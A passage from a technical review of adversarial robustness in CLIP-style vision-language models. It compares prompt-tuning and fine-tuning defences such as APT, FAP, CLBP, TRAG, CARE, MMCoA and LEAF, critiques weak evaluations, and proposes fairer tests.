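About half of the shared prompt's 11-point gain under AutoAttack comes from classifying more clean images correctly, and the other half from resisting the attack better. With hand-written prompts, about 26% of the images that the model classified correctly before the attack were still correct afterward. With the shared prompt, the figure was 36%. If it had stayed at 26%, the shared prompt's higher clean accuracy alone would have brought its score under AutoAttack to about 14%.

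Li and colleagues' AutoAttack comparison leaves out the linear layer, which was slightly more robust than APT under PGD with the same data. The results are good evidence that a learned prompt helps a robust encoder against an attacker who knows the prompt, but they don't show that it helps more than a classifier without text would.

### Why the encoder matters so much

A simplified picture, with two dimensions instead of the hundreds in CLIP's embeddings, can illustrate why the same kind of prompt works on one encoder and fails on another.

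Let z be the embedding of a dog photograph, scaled to length one, and let d be the text vector for "dog" minus the text vector for "cat". CLIP prefers "dog" when z·d, the sum of the products of their entries, is positive. The boundary between the two answers is where z·d equals zero, and the distance from z to this boundary is

z·d / ‖d‖

This distance can never be more than 1, because z has length one. An attack moves z, and a learned prompt changes d.

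Suppose z is (1, 0) and hand-written prompts give d = (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. The distance from z to the decision boundary is then 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. A learned prompt that changes d to (0.4, 0.3) raises the distance to 0.8. An attacker who can shift the embedding by 0.7 in any direction can change the prediction under the hand-written prompts but not under the learned one, even with full knowledge of it. If the attacker can shift the embedding by more than 1, no prompt can prevent this, because the boundary is at most 1 away from z for any d.

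In this example, an attacker's ignorance of the learned prompt adds a little extra protection. Someone who knows only the hand-written prompt would push the embedding straight towards the old boundary and would need a shift of 0.83 to cross the new one. Someone who knows the learned prompt needs only 0.8. A shift of 0.82 therefore succeeds only if the attacker knows the learned prompt. In hundreds of dimensions, the old and new directions can differ much more, and so can the two distances.

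Real embeddings are much closer to the boundary than this. In the dog example, the similarities were 0.28 for "dog" and 0.24 for "cat". If the two text embeddings have a similarity of 0.76, which is typical of CLIP's class names, d has a length of about 0.69 and the boundary is only 0.06 away. Liu and colleagues, who developed CLBP, prove a more conservative bound for any number of classes. If the right class leads by γ, no shift shorter than γ/2 can change the answer. In the dog example γ is 0.04, so the bound only covers shifts shorter than 0.02.

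The image encoder affects how far an attack can shift an image's embedding. At 4/255, Schlarmann and colleagues found that attacked images were more than three times as far from their original embeddings with the original CLIP as with FARE's encoder. Adversarial fine-tuning reduces the shift, so a prompt can move the decision boundary far enough to classify some attacked images correctly. With a standard encoder, the shift is probably too large for this to work.

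Li and colleagues instead attribute APT's failure on standard encoders to the prompt having far fewer trainable parameters than the encoders. The earlier explanation suggests that adding more parameters would not solve the problem if they changed only the text embeddings.

Moving the boundary can also make a model less robust on new classes. Chen and colleagues show this with a two-dimensional example in which the horizontal direction represents real meaning and the vertical direction represents a shortcut. The training classes are centred on (1.5, 3) and (−1.5, −3), so their vertical gap is twice their horizontal gap. Ordinary adversarial prompt tuning relied mainly on the vertical direction and was very robust on these classes. Its robust accuracy was 0% on new classes that kept the same horizontal positions but swapped vertical ones.

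### Attacks on the wrong model

Gradient masking can also make robustness figures too high. It occurs when following a model's gradients doesn't lead to harmful perturbations, even though such perturbations exist. One warning sign is that a single-step attack does more damage than one with many steps.

In *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers* (2024), Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues found this sign in prompts for ordinary image classifiers, which have no text encoder. (Chen and colleagues have a different method that is also called ADAPT.) The prompt is a set of trainable vectors that enter a frozen vision transformer alongside the image patches, and a trainable linear layer picks the class.

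They first trained such prompts on attacked CIFAR-10 images, but computed the attacks on the frozen network without its prompt. The resulting model classified 93.2% of clean images correctly and 87.6% after ten steps of PGD, again computed without the prompt. A one-step attack lowered accuracy to 78.9%. When they computed PGD with the prompt included, accuracy fell to 1.15%.

Eskandar and colleagues call this gradient masking, but the term doesn't quite fit because the full model's gradients worked very well, as the 1.15% result shows. The earlier attacks used the gradients of a different model, the one without the prompt. This mismatch may also explain the warning sign, because extra steps fit the perturbation more closely to that model and make it less likely to work on the full one.

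Keeping the prompt secret would not have made this defence work. Eskandar and colleagues also used RayS, an attack that repeatedly queries the model and needs no gradients. Against a similar model, with prompts in every layer and a retrained patch-embedding layer, RayS cut accuracy from 94.8% to 5.1%. An attacker who could only send images and see the answers would have had almost as much success as one who knew everything. A secret prompt can protect against an attacker who gets only one try, but it is a poor defence for a public service that answers unlimited queries.

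AdvPT also trains and tests on attacks that ignore the prompt, but its prompt is in the text encoder and has no effect on the image embedding. Zhang and colleagues' PGD attack only pushes that embedding away from its starting point, so it would produce the same perturbations whether or not the attacker knew the prompt. To benefit from knowing the prompt, an attacker has to include the learned text in the loss.

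ADAPT includes the prompt when computing the training attacks, as APT does for text. With prompts in every layer and the retrained patch embedding, robust accuracy against PGD attackers who know the prompt rose to between 38% and 40%, depending on the loss. This is some evidence that prompts can defend a standard encoder if they change how it processes images. Spreading the same number of prompt vectors over more layers also helped. Accuracy under attack was 18.3% with all 96 vectors in the first layer and 25.7% with 12 in each of eight layers.

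AutoAttack roughly halved ADAPT's best results, to between 18% and 20%, while full adversarial fine-tuning scored 34.8% in the same test. The AutoAttack figures may be too high, since one of the older methods in the comparison scored better under AutoAttack (15.3%) than under PGD (12.1%), which should not happen with a stronger set of attacks.

*NAP-Tuning* (2025), the follow-up to AdvPT from Zhang's group, also changes the image encoder's features. It adds prompts for images as well as text, and small modules that correct the features inside the model. The paper describes this as a shift from "purely input-side alignment" to repairing the features themselves.

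### When the attacker knows everything but the attack is weak

In more recent work on prompts, the attacker usually knows the prompt. Chen and colleagues compute their attacks against the learned prompt's text embeddings, and Liu and colleagues give the attacker access to every part of CLBP. But an attack that uses this knowledge can still be too weak to find the harmful perturbations.

CLBP's 32 randomly altered copies of each image change from run to run, so a gradient computed on one set may be inaccurate for the next. The standard remedy, expectation over transformation, computes the gradient for several random draws at each step and follows the average. Liu and colleagues applied it to two datasets. The table compares the results with those of their main test and with FAP's. All the models trained on 16 images per class, and all the attacks used 100 steps at 1/255.

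| Method and attack | Textures | Caltech101 |
|---|---|---|
| CLBP, main test | 57.6% | 92.0% |
| CLBP, new random copies at each step, one draw | 22.9% | 68.6% |
| CLBP, the same with four draws averaged | 19.3% | 60.4% |
| FAP, main test | 31.3% | 67.3% |

When the attack averages over four draws, CLBP scores lower than FAP on both datasets, although it scored about 25 points higher in the main test. FAP has no random component, so averaging would not strengthen the attack on it. Most of CLBP's drop occurs between the main test and the single-draw attack, before any averaging. Liu and colleagues don't explain this drop, but they mention that the later attacks didn't fix the random seed, which may mean that the main one did.

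They conclude that CLBP's gain is not an artefact of gradient masking, because CLBP still beats R-TPT, a test-time defence that also uses random copies. With four draws, a version of CLBP trained on ImageNet led R-TPT by 16 points on textures and 27 on Caltech101. It also outscored FAP trained on ImageNet, even though FAP faced a weaker attack. The CLBP models in the table, which were trained on 16 images per class, led R-TPT by only two to three points.

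Other results in the same paper also suggest that the main test was too weak. Restarting PGD from eight random positions instead of one lowered CLBP's accuracy from 85.2% to 54.9% on Oxford Pets and from 57.6% to 37.8% on textures, so the single run in the main test had missed many successful perturbations. Accuracy also depended heavily on the number of copies. On textures at 4/255, it was 10.3% with one copy, 19.4% with two and 47.2% with four. The four-copy result is far above the 19.3% that CLBP scored at only 1/255 when the attack averaged its gradients, so the choice of attack made more difference than a fourfold change in the budget.

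Liu and colleagues also report results for AutoAttack, but they used only two of its four attacks, the improved versions of PGD. They left out FAB and, more importantly, Square Attack, the only one of the four that needs no gradients. They cite earlier papers that did the same and mention the computation required, which is a real obstacle. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that running AutoAttack on 1,000 images took 5.4 hours for one large classifier on a high-end GPU. But Square Attack is one of the more useful checks for a defence with random components.

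The shortened AutoAttack is more informative about FAP. After training on ImageNet, FAP scored 43.9% on Oxford Pets under ten-step PGD at 1/255 and 30.2% under the shortened AutoAttack's two improved attacks. On textures, its score fell from 16.5% to 14.3%. Undefended CLIP scored 1% and 3% on these datasets under PGD, so FAP's prompts kept most of their measured gain against a stronger attack.

### A test that would settle the conflict

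The missing experiment would test AdvPT's prompts on CLIP's standard encoder against an attacker who knows them. It should also include APT, hand-written prompts and prompts trained on clean images, with the same perturbation budgets throughout and the same training images for all the learned prompts. The clean-trained prompts are needed to separate robustness from a better fit to the dataset.

The attack should work as follows:

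1. Put the final learned prompt into the text encoder and compute every perturbation against the resulting text embeddings.
2. Run all four AutoAttack attacks, including Square Attack.
3. If the defence has random components, average the gradients over more and more draws until accuracy stops falling.
4. Add restarts until they no longer make a difference.
5. Run the same attack on the undefended model. If it still gets many images right at a large budget, the attack is too weak.

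Zhang and colleagues' PGD test would have failed the last check, since undefended CLIP still got many images right at 16/255.

Wang and colleagues propose a way to compare models without attacking them. It measures how well the edges in an image line up with the places where the model is most sensitive to changes, and it ranked pairs of models in the same order as standard attacks about 84% of the time. They treat PGD and AutoAttack as references, not as definitive measures of robustness. Their method could be a quick first check on a new prompt, but that level of agreement is too low to settle whether a particular gain is real.

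In the closest existing result, Zhou, Xia and colleagues measured a gain of about two points for text prompts on a standard encoder at 1/255. If AdvPT's prompts gained about as much against an attacker who knows them, almost all of their published advantage would disappear.

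## Which training carries over to unseen classes, and what it costs on clean images

Stronger attacks changed the ranking of learned prompts. Training data and settings can change the ranking of methods that fine-tune the image encoder just as much. A method that leads by ten points in the paper that introduced it may trail in another group's tests, even when both groups use the same version of CLIP.

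### How data and settings move the baselines

In *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need*, Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024) reported that TGA-ZSR beat the best earlier method, PMG-AFT, by 9.58 points in robust accuracy. They trained on Tiny-ImageNet and tested with PGD.

TGA-ZSR's lead over PMG-AFT did not hold when the training data changed. When Cui and colleagues trained models with both methods on ImageNet for their October 2026 paper, PMG-AFT was five points ahead at 1/255 and almost three at 2/255, while TGA-ZSR was one point ahead at 4/255. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* reports a much worse result for TGA-ZSR on unseen datasets at 4/255, 10.3% compared with 23.6% for PMG-AFT. Under a Carlini–Wagner attack of the same size, TGA-ZSR scored 0.16%. That test used the original code and settings, which Yu and colleagues had chosen for images of 64 by 64 pixels. The resulting model also had the best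 clean accuracy on ImageNet, 83.4%, so the attacks used in training may have been too weak to prepare it for a test at 4/255.

TeCoA looks worse than it is when trained with its original recipe. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* confirms that the newer recipe from Schlarmann and colleagues works better and uses it throughout. Cui and colleagues kept each method's original recipe. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Dong and colleagues, July 2026) retrained four methods with ten-step attacks and shared settings.

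Both groups trained TeCoA on ImageNet at 4/255 with ViT-B/32, CLIP's basic image encoder. On attacked ImageNet images, TeCoA scored 8.8% with the original recipe and 28.6% with the newer one. FARE, which already used a ten-step attack, scored 13.4% and 19.1%, respectively. TeCoA was thus well behind FARE on its own training classes in one paper and well ahead in the other. Differences in the tests are unlikely to explain this reversal, since Nguyen and colleagues used AutoAttack and Cui and colleagues used a shortened version of it.

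### How TRAG limits drift

Cui and colleagues' new method, TRAG (textual response-aware guidance), tries to combine the strengths of FARE and AGFT. It works on the drift of an image embedding, meaning the difference between the embedding that the model in training gives an attacked image and the one that the original CLIP gives the clean image:

Δr = r(x + δ) − r₀(x)

Here r and r₀ are the two models' embeddings of the image, scaled to length one. If s is a text embedding, also of length one, the drift Δr changes the image's similarity to that text by s · Δr. The change therefore depends on the drift's direction as well as its length. A drift from "dog" towards "cat" can change the answer, but a drift at right angles to both text embeddings leaves the image's similarity to each unchanged.

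FARE's loss on unit-length embeddings is ‖Δr‖², which penalizes changes in every direction equally. It gives some protection for any text, but no extra protection along the directions in which meanings differ.

Copying the original model's class probabilities, as AGFT does, has nearly the reverse effect. At equal temperatures and for small drifts, Cui and colleagues show that the loss is approximately

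(1 / 4τ²) · Σᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ [(sᵢ − sⱼ) · Δr]²

This penalizes drift along the line between each pair of class names, weighting each pair by the product of its two probabilities. For the dog photograph, with probabilities of 98.0% for dog, 1.8% for cat and 0.2% for bee, the dog and cat pair gets nearly nine-tenths of the weight. The cat and bee pair gets almost none, and a word outside the list has no penalty of its own.

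TRAG looks for further directions in the text encoder. CLIP turns a class name into a few input vectors before the text encoder processes it, and a small change to these vectors moves the text embedding. Cui and colleagues treat such movements as stand-ins for related meanings that the class list doesn't name. They prepare a penalty for each class name before training starts:

1. Take the 1,000 ImageNet class names, without a template.
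2. For each name, compute how every number in the text embedding responds to a small change in every number of the input. These responses form a matrix J, the Jacobian.
3. Split J into perpendicular directions in the embedding space, each with a strength σ that measures how far the text embedding moves that way.
4. Build a matrix W that penalizes drift along each direction in proportion to σ, divided by the square root of the number of tokens in the name.

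For each training image, the original CLIP then computes how well the clean image fits each of the 1,000 names. TRAG averages the matrices with these probabilities as weights and rescales the result, M, so that the total penalty is the same for every image. The loss is

L = L_TeCoA + λ · Δrᵀ M Δr

with λ set to 15. The attack raises this whole loss in five PGD steps, and training lowers it.

The choice to make the penalty proportional to σ rather than σ² comes from a proof about how to divide a fixed total penalty. Suppose two directions have strengths σ of 3 and 1, with a total penalty of 4 to divide between them. The worst-case error in each direction is σ² divided by its penalty. An equal split gives a total error of 9/2 + 1/2 = 5. A split in proportion to σ² gives 9/3.6 + 1/0.4, which is also 5. A split in proportion to σ gives 9/3 + 1/1 = 4, and no other split gives a lower total.

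The proof assumes that the input vectors are equally likely to change in any direction, although most such changes don't produce a real word. Before training, Cui and colleagues checked how closely the resulting directions relate to real classes by comparing each penalty with the spread of the class names' text embeddings in 13 datasets. TRAG's match was closer but still loose, averaging 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.15 for probability matching.

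### What TRAG gains, and where the gain comes from

Cui and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, and they also developed AGFT, the closest competitor under attack. All the models used ViT-B/32, were trained on ImageNet, and faced attacks of the same size as in training. The published averages include ImageNet, but the table covers only the other 15 datasets.

| Method | Clean, trained at 1/255 | Robust, 1/255 | Clean, trained at 2/255 | Robust, 2/255 |
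|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 55.8% | 38.4% | 48.8% | 26.5% |
| PMG-AFT | 59.1% | 42.5% | 53.6% | 32.0% |
| FARE | 62.0% | 39.1% | 57.1% | 29.7% |
| TGA-ZSR | 57.3% | 36.9% | 51.4% | 28.7% |
| QT-AFT | 61.1% | 39.9% | 56.1% | 30.2% |
| AGFT | 60.8% | 43.3% | 56.1% | 33.7% |
| TRAG | 63.0% | 43.9% | 58.8% | 34.7% |

The original CLIP scores just under 66% on clean images from these datasets. TRAG lowers clean accuracy by about three points at 1/255 and seven at 2/255, compared with ten and seventeen for TeCoA.

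TRAG's lead is small but unlikely to be due to chance. In five training runs per method at 2/255, every TRAG run beat every run of the other methods on both averages. Part of the published lead, however, comes from classes seen in training. On attacked ImageNet images at 2/255, TRAG scored 41.5% and AGFT 32.8%. Leaving ImageNet out of the average reduces TRAG's lead over AGFT under attack from 1.5 points to 1.0.

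The text encoder's responses account for only a little of the improvement. Cui and colleagues also trained a version with TRAG's recipe and TeCoA's loss that penalized drift equally in all directions, as FARE does. Over all 16 datasets at 2/255, it averaged 58.7% on clean images and 34.4% under attack. This beat every earlier method in the comparison, and TRAG's matrices added only 0.9 and 0.7 points to these averages. When they assigned the matrices to the wrong class names, clean accuracy fell by 0.8 points and robust accuracy by 0.3. Using only the ten class names of CIFAR-10 still beat the earlier methods. Most of the gain seems to come from combining TeCoA's loss with a limit on drift, and perhaps from the training recipe, since TRAG makes five passes over the data with a five-step attack while the older methods kept their own settings.

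TRAG is not expensive. Preparing the matrices took about six minutes and training took 4.1 hours on two consumer GPUs, the same as TeCoA.

Under attack, FARE, which trains without text, kept embeddings closer to the original CLIP's than any other published method in the comparison. Its average squared distance was 0.19, against 0.27 for TRAG and 0.61 for AGFT. But of the images that the original CLIP classified correctly when clean, FARE got only 39.7% right under attack, compared with 45.0% for AGFT and 46.3% for TRAG. The direction in which an attack moves an embedding evidently matters too, so a small shift can harm classification more than a larger one.

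For LLaVA, keeping the embeddings close to their original positions matters more than preserving their match with class names. Cui and colleagues put larger versions of the same encoders into LLaVA and attacked it at 2/255. On COCO captions, AGFT scored 38.4 and TeCoA 40.4, while FARE scored 70.1, QT-AFT 71.3 and TRAG 73.5. AGFT preserves the match with class names but lets the embeddings move, and LLaVA's language model depends on their original positions. A method's results on unseen classes are therefore a poor predictor of its performance inside a larger system.

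### Training every method on web captions

Cui and colleagues also fine-tuned the methods on CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, and added AdvFLYP. The table gives results for CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder at 2/255. Classification is the average over all 16 datasets. Retrieval is the share of Flickr30k photographs for which the model ranked a correct caption first.

| Method | Classification, clean | Classification, attacked | Retrieval, clean | Retrieval, attacked |
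|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 50.9% | 25.9% | 69.2% | 45.0% |
| PMG-AFT | 55.5% | 32.5% | 76.0% | 54.7% |
| FARE | 59.4% | 30.1% | 78.7% | 52.5% |
| TGA-ZSR | 56.6% | 27.5% | 75.1% | 49.3% |
| QT-AFT | 60.0% | 32.6% | 80.6% | 55.1% |
| AGFT | 56.9% | 33.9% | 77.2% | 56.8% |
| AdvFLYP | 57.0% | 29.0% | 75.9% | 54.0% |
| TRAG | 61.8% | 35.1% | 81.1% | 58.7% |

TRAG also performed best with CoCa and SigLIP, two other models that match images with text. With SigLIP, it correctly classified 43.8% of attacked images, compared with 40.9% for AGFT.

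Xing and colleagues found AdvFLYP ahead of PMG-AFT, but AdvFLYP was trained on image-text pairs from the web and PMG-AFT on ImageNet. In this comparison, both were trained on the same web pairs, and PMG-AFT is 3.5 points more robust at classification. At least part of AdvFLYP's earlier lead therefore probably came from its data.

Cui and colleagues also trained seven of these methods on ImageNet, with the same encoder and budget, so their results show the effect of changing the training data. Training on CC3M instead of ImageNet made all seven methods more robust on scenes and less robust on pets. TRAG's robust accuracy rose from 25.2% to 30.8% on scenes and fell from 64.6% to 48.5% on pets. ImageNet contains many dogs and relatively few scenes, so each training set seems to help most on the kinds of images it contains. Averaged over the 15 datasets other than ImageNet, six of the seven methods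 were less robust after training on CC3M, while PMG-AFT gained two points.

A different mix of test datasets could therefore make either training set look like the better one.

### Merging a text-guided encoder with a text-free one

Nguyen and colleagues observe that TeCoA and similar methods do better on class names from training, while FARE carries over better to unseen datasets. Their method, CARE, therefore trains an encoder with TeCoA's loss (the "alignment expert") and another with FARE's loss (the "invariance expert") at the same time and merges them.

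Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks works badly if they have drifted far apart. CARE therefore gives each expert an extra term that ties it to the other on clean images. The alignment expert has to produce image embeddings similar to the invariance expert's, and the invariance expert has to produce class scores similar to the alignment expert's. Each training step then works as follows:

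1. Attack the images with five PGD steps that disturb the alignment expert's class scores and the invariance expert's embeddings together.
2. Continue from there with five more steps for each expert separately, using that expert's own loss.
3. Update each expert on its own attacked images, with the extra term included.
4. Move a third encoder slightly towards the average of the two:

θ ← 0.999 · θ + 0.001 · (½ θ_align + ½ θ_inv)

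Developers keep only this third encoder, so CARE takes no extra computation to run. Training the large version of CLIP with CARE took 83 hours, compared with about 50 for TeCoA or FARE alone, and used roughly twice as much memory.

With that large version, trained and attacked at 4/255, CARE scored 47.1% on ImageNet and averaged 34.5% on 13 unseen datasets, each two to three points above the better of TeCoA and FARE. Its clean accuracy on the unseen datasets was 62.2%, about a point above FARE's. When trained at 2/255, CARE was again the most robust, but its clean accuracy on the unseen datasets was 63.6%, more than three points below FARE's. The figures for TeCoA and FARE match those Schlarmann and colleagues had published, so these two models were probably not retrained for the comparison.

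By the end of training at 4/255, the invariance expert was better than ordinary FARE on both ImageNet and unseen datasets. The alignment expert had higher robust accuracy than TeCoA on ImageNet (49.4% versus 44.3%) but lower on unseen datasets (28.4% versus 31.9%). Nguyen and colleagues think that better image embeddings helped the alignment expert overfit to ImageNet's classes. This is fairly direct evidence that making a model more robust on known class names can make it less robust on other classes.

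It is less clear that CARE needs its more elaborate parts. In tests with ViT-B/32, a simpler method replaced the extra terms by periodically overwriting both experts with the merged weights, and robust accuracy fell by only 0.6 points on unseen datasets and 1.7 on ImageNet. Removing the shared start to the attack slightly raised robustness on unseen datasets but lowered clean accuracy by about two points. Averaging weights over thousands of training steps may also help by itself, but Nguyen and colleagues did not try it with TeCoA or FARE alone.

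### One encoder and one budget

Both groups report results for ViT-B/32 trained on ImageNet and attacked at 4/255. They share 12 unseen datasets, and comparing results on those allows a closer comparison than the published averages. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy. The columns headed "own recipe" come from Cui and colleagues, and those headed "shared recipe" from Nguyen and colleagues.

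| Method | ImageNet, own recipe | 12 unseen, own recipe | ImageNet, shared recipe | 12 unseen, shared recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 40.0 / 8.8 | 37.0 / 15.0 | 57.8 / 28.6 | 39.9 / 21.0 |
| PMG-AFT | 46.8 / 14.5 | 41.2 / 18.4 | 57.0 / 27.4 | 42.0 / 21.9 |
| TGA-ZSR | 61.0 / 23.2 | 42.6 / 19.0 | 57.9 / 28.8 | 40.2 / 21.3 |
| FARE | 47.6 / 13.4 | 46.6 / 18.6 | 52.7 / 19.1 | 47.3 / 21.3 |
| QT-AFT | 45.5 / 13.5 | 47.4 / 19.6 | – | – |
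| AGFT | 53.8 / 21.0 | 48.1 / 22.1 | – | – |
| TRAG | 66.6 / 25.1 | 52.7 / 22.9 | – | – |
| CARE | – | – | 61.1 / 25.4 | 49.1 / 23.5 |

Both groups find that FARE is four to ten points more accurate than TeCoA, PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR on clean images from unseen datasets. This advantage disappears under attack, where all four methods score between 21% and 22% with the shared recipe. Nguyen and colleagues' claim that training without text carries over better is therefore well supported for clean images, but not for attacked ones.

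The shared recipe also removes most of the differences among the three methods that use class names. In Cui and colleagues' tests, TGA-ZSR was 21 points ahead of TeCoA on clean ImageNet images, but under the shared recipe the two methods' results are almost the same, perhaps because TGA-ZSR's attention terms had little influence there.

TRAG and CARE have the best results on unseen datasets in their respective comparisons. Both combine TeCoA's loss with a way of keeping image embeddings close to the original CLIP's. Two groups found this combination effective using quite different methods, which makes that finding more credible than either group's lead over its rivals. At this budget, both still lose a lot of accuracy on clean images. The original CLIP scores 63.3% across the 12 datasets, while TRAG scores more than ten points lower and CARE about fourteen points lower.

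### Comparisons that are still missing

No one has tested TRAG and CARE against each other, and the table doesn't show which is better because the training recipes and attacks differ. A useful test would train both, along with AGFT and QT-AFT, for the same number of passes with the same PGD steps. It should also include TeCoA's loss with a plain limit on drift, since that combination came close to TRAG.

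A bigger gap is the lack of a comparison between prompt tuning and full fine-tuning on equal data. Researchers often train and test prompts on images from the same dataset, and many prompt methods start from a robust encoder. If a prompt does better on flowers than a model fully fine-tuned on ImageNet, that may be because the prompt was trained on those kinds of flowers.

The closest evidence favours full fine-tuning over prompt training when data is plentiful. Zhou, Xia and colleagues trained an image prompt on all of ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 1/255 and measured 25.2% robust accuracy on other datasets. Full fine-tuning with TeCoA's original recipe gave 38.4% at the same limit in Cui and colleagues' tests, but the test datasets and attacks were different. With little data, prompt training could well do better, because a prompt has far fewer parameters to overfit.

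Researchers could measure how much data full fine-tuning needs before it overtakes a learned prompt by training FAP, TeCoA and FARE from the same standard encoder, first on the same 16 images from each ImageNet class and then on the full dataset. They would then test all the models on the same unseen datasets, with attacks that use the final model and any learned prompt.

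## Whether the text input must be defended as well

Nearly all the defences compared so far are designed for an attacker who can change only the image. They keep the text encoder frozen and use its embeddings as a trusted target. Even TRAG, which measures how the text encoder responds to small changes in its input, uses those measurements only to train the image encoder.

### Who writes the text

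The assumption that an attacker can change only the image is reasonable for ordinary classification. The operator writes a sentence for each class once, computes the embeddings and stores them. Someone who uploads an altered photograph has no access to the stored embeddings, and an attacker who could change the stored text could probably change the system's answers directly. Dong, Koniusz and colleagues similarly argue in *Robustifying Zero-Shot Vision Language Models by Subspaces Alignment* that a system can keep its class prompts internal, so their main tests attack only the images.

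Defending only the image input is not enough when users supply the text. In an image search, the user types a query and CLIP ranks the images by their similarity to it. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion pass the user's prompt through CLIP's text encoder. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) also worry about filters that use CLIP to find unsafe images, because a slightly altered query could miss some of them. But operators usually write those queries themselves, so search and image generation are clearer cases for defending the text.

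Text also has no obvious equivalent of a budget of 1/255. "A photo of a dog" and "a photo of a wolf" differ by one word, and CLIP should treat them differently. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 56.5% of word-level attacks changed the meaning of the sentence. They therefore let the attacker change only single characters, but even that can turn "cat" into "car".

### Training both encoders together

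Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, attack whole words. (This is a third Zhou group, separate from those behind FAP and PFPT.) Their method, MMCoA, updates both of CLIP's encoders with the loss

L = ½ · L(attacked image, clean text) + ½ · L(clean image, attacked text)

Both halves are cross-entropy losses like TeCoA's. Zhou and colleagues rejected matching attacked images with attacked text, because neither would be a reliable reference for the other. They also rejected matching images only with images and text only with text, because nothing would then keep the two encoders aligned.

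The image attack is PGD at 1/255. The text attack, BERT-Attack, uses a language model to suggest ten replacements for a word and keeps the one that moves the text embedding furthest. It may replace one token per sentence, usually the class name because changing that has the most effect. The joint attack combines the two.

The table shows results on ImageNet after training on ImageNet.

| Training | Clean | Image attack | Text attack | Joint attack |
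|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.2% | 0.8% | 13.7% | 1.8% |
| Both encoders, clean data | 64.6% | 3.9% | 17.6% | 3.5% |
| TeCoA | 63.3% | 41.5% | 15.8% | 12.0% |
| MMCoA | 67.8% | 46.6% | 41.3% | 30.0% |

Text attacks do more harm when there are more classes to confuse. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, they lowered the original CLIP's accuracy only from 88.6% to 79.7%.

The original CLIP scored higher under the joint attack than under the image attack alone, even though an attacker with more freedom should do at least as much damage. This is probably because PGD fitted each perturbation to the original sentences, which BERT-Attack then changed. The joint figures are therefore probably too high for every model. Zhou and colleagues also tried Co-Attack, which changes the text first and then fits the image perturbation to the new text. But the original CLIP scored 39.7% on CIFAR-10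 under Co-Attack and only 11.7% under the simpler joint attack, so Co-Attack is not a reliable worst case either.

Defending both inputs lowers accuracy when only one is attacked. Under text attack, the model scored 50.8% on ImageNet when trained with only the text half of the loss, and nine points less when trained with both halves. The drop on CIFAR-100 was similar, from 83.0% to 75.4%. Under image attack the drop was small, with MMCoA about one point below TeCoA on CIFAR-100 and half a point below on CIFAR-10.

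The gains shrink on datasets that the training did not use. On 14 datasets other than ImageNet, MMCoA averaged 21.9% under joint attack and TeCoA 20.5%. TeCoA was slightly ahead under image attack. Zhou and colleagues conclude that none of the methods improved much on the original CLIP against text attacks, and they suggest that training on clean text may work better when the new classes are very different from the training classes. This makes sense if MMCoA mostly learns which replacements BERT-Attack makes for ImageNet's class names, since a new dataset has other names.

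Retrieval is a better test of text that comes from users. On COCO under Co-Attack at 2/255, MMCoA ranked a correct caption first for 13.2% of images, compared with 10.9% for TeCoA. When the model had to find the image that matched a text query, as in an image search, both scored 7.4%.

### Fine-tuning the text encoder alone

LEAF, the method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, applies FARE's idea to text. It trains the text encoder g to give an altered caption the same embedding that the original text encoder g₀ gives the unaltered one:

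L = max over t′ of ‖g(t′) − g₀(t)‖²

Here t′ may differ from the caption t by at most k single-character insertions, deletions or replacements. Training uses k = 1.

PGD cannot search for t′ directly, because there is nothing halfway between two letters. An existing attack called Charmer tests every position in the sentence, which is slow and hard to run on many captions at once. LEAF uses a cheaper search:

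1. Choose 50 random positions in the caption and try putting a space at each one.
2. Keep the position where the space moves the embedding furthest.
3. Try 50 random characters at that position and keep the most harmful one.

LEAF took 3.2 seconds to attack a batch of 128 captions, compared with 15 seconds for the fastest version of Charmer and 118 for the more thorough one. After one pass of training, accuracy under text attack was only slightly lower with LEAF (59.8%) than with either version of Charmer (60.2%).

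LEAF also rejects any change that creates a new English word. Without this rule, clean accuracy on ImageNet fell to 65.5%, from 74.7% with the same image encoder and the original text encoder. Training without the rule presumably made the encoder represent words such as "car" and "cat" too similarly, which would make class names harder to distinguish.

The full training used 80,000 web captions and 30 passes. FARE and LEAF both aim at the original CLIP's embeddings, so a developer can train the two encoders separately and then use them together. That allowed Abad Rocamora and colleagues to test every combination of standard and robust encoders. For the text attacks, CLIP sorted news items into four topics by comparing each item with one picture per topic, and the attacker could change one character. The results are for the large version of CLIP:

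| Robust encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked at 2/255 | News, clean | News, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| Image only | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
| Text only | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| Both | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

Each robust encoder protects against attacks on its own input but does almost nothing against attacks on the other. Adding the robust text encoder to the robust image encoder lowered accuracy under image attack by 1.6 points, and by 2.1 and 0.5 points on two larger models.

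For retrieval, the attacker changed one or two characters of a COCO query to bring its embedding closer to that of an unrelated sentence. With the original encoders, the right image came first for 49.1% of unaltered queries and 30.7% of queries with two changed characters. When both encoders were robust, the figures were 48.7% and 40.2%. For the largest model tested, the figure for unaltered queries fell further, from 60.6% to 56.0%, although some of that loss may come from its image encoder.

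Image generators need only the text encoder from a vision-language model. Abad Rocamora and colleagues put LEAF's encoders into Stable Diffusion XL without retraining the rest of the system, then altered two characters in each prompt. With the original encoders, two of the first five COCO captions produced completely different pictures. With LEAF, all five pictures resembled the originals, although some details, such as the number of objects, were wrong. LEAF's pictures also matched the unaltered captions better across the larger test.

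As a side effect, LEAF makes it easier to reconstruct a caption from its embedding. The share of words recovered rose from 34% to 46% on the large CLIP model. Abad Rocamora and colleagues count this as an improvement in interpretability, but it would be a drawback for anyone who stores embeddings of private text.

### Varying the text to train a better image encoder

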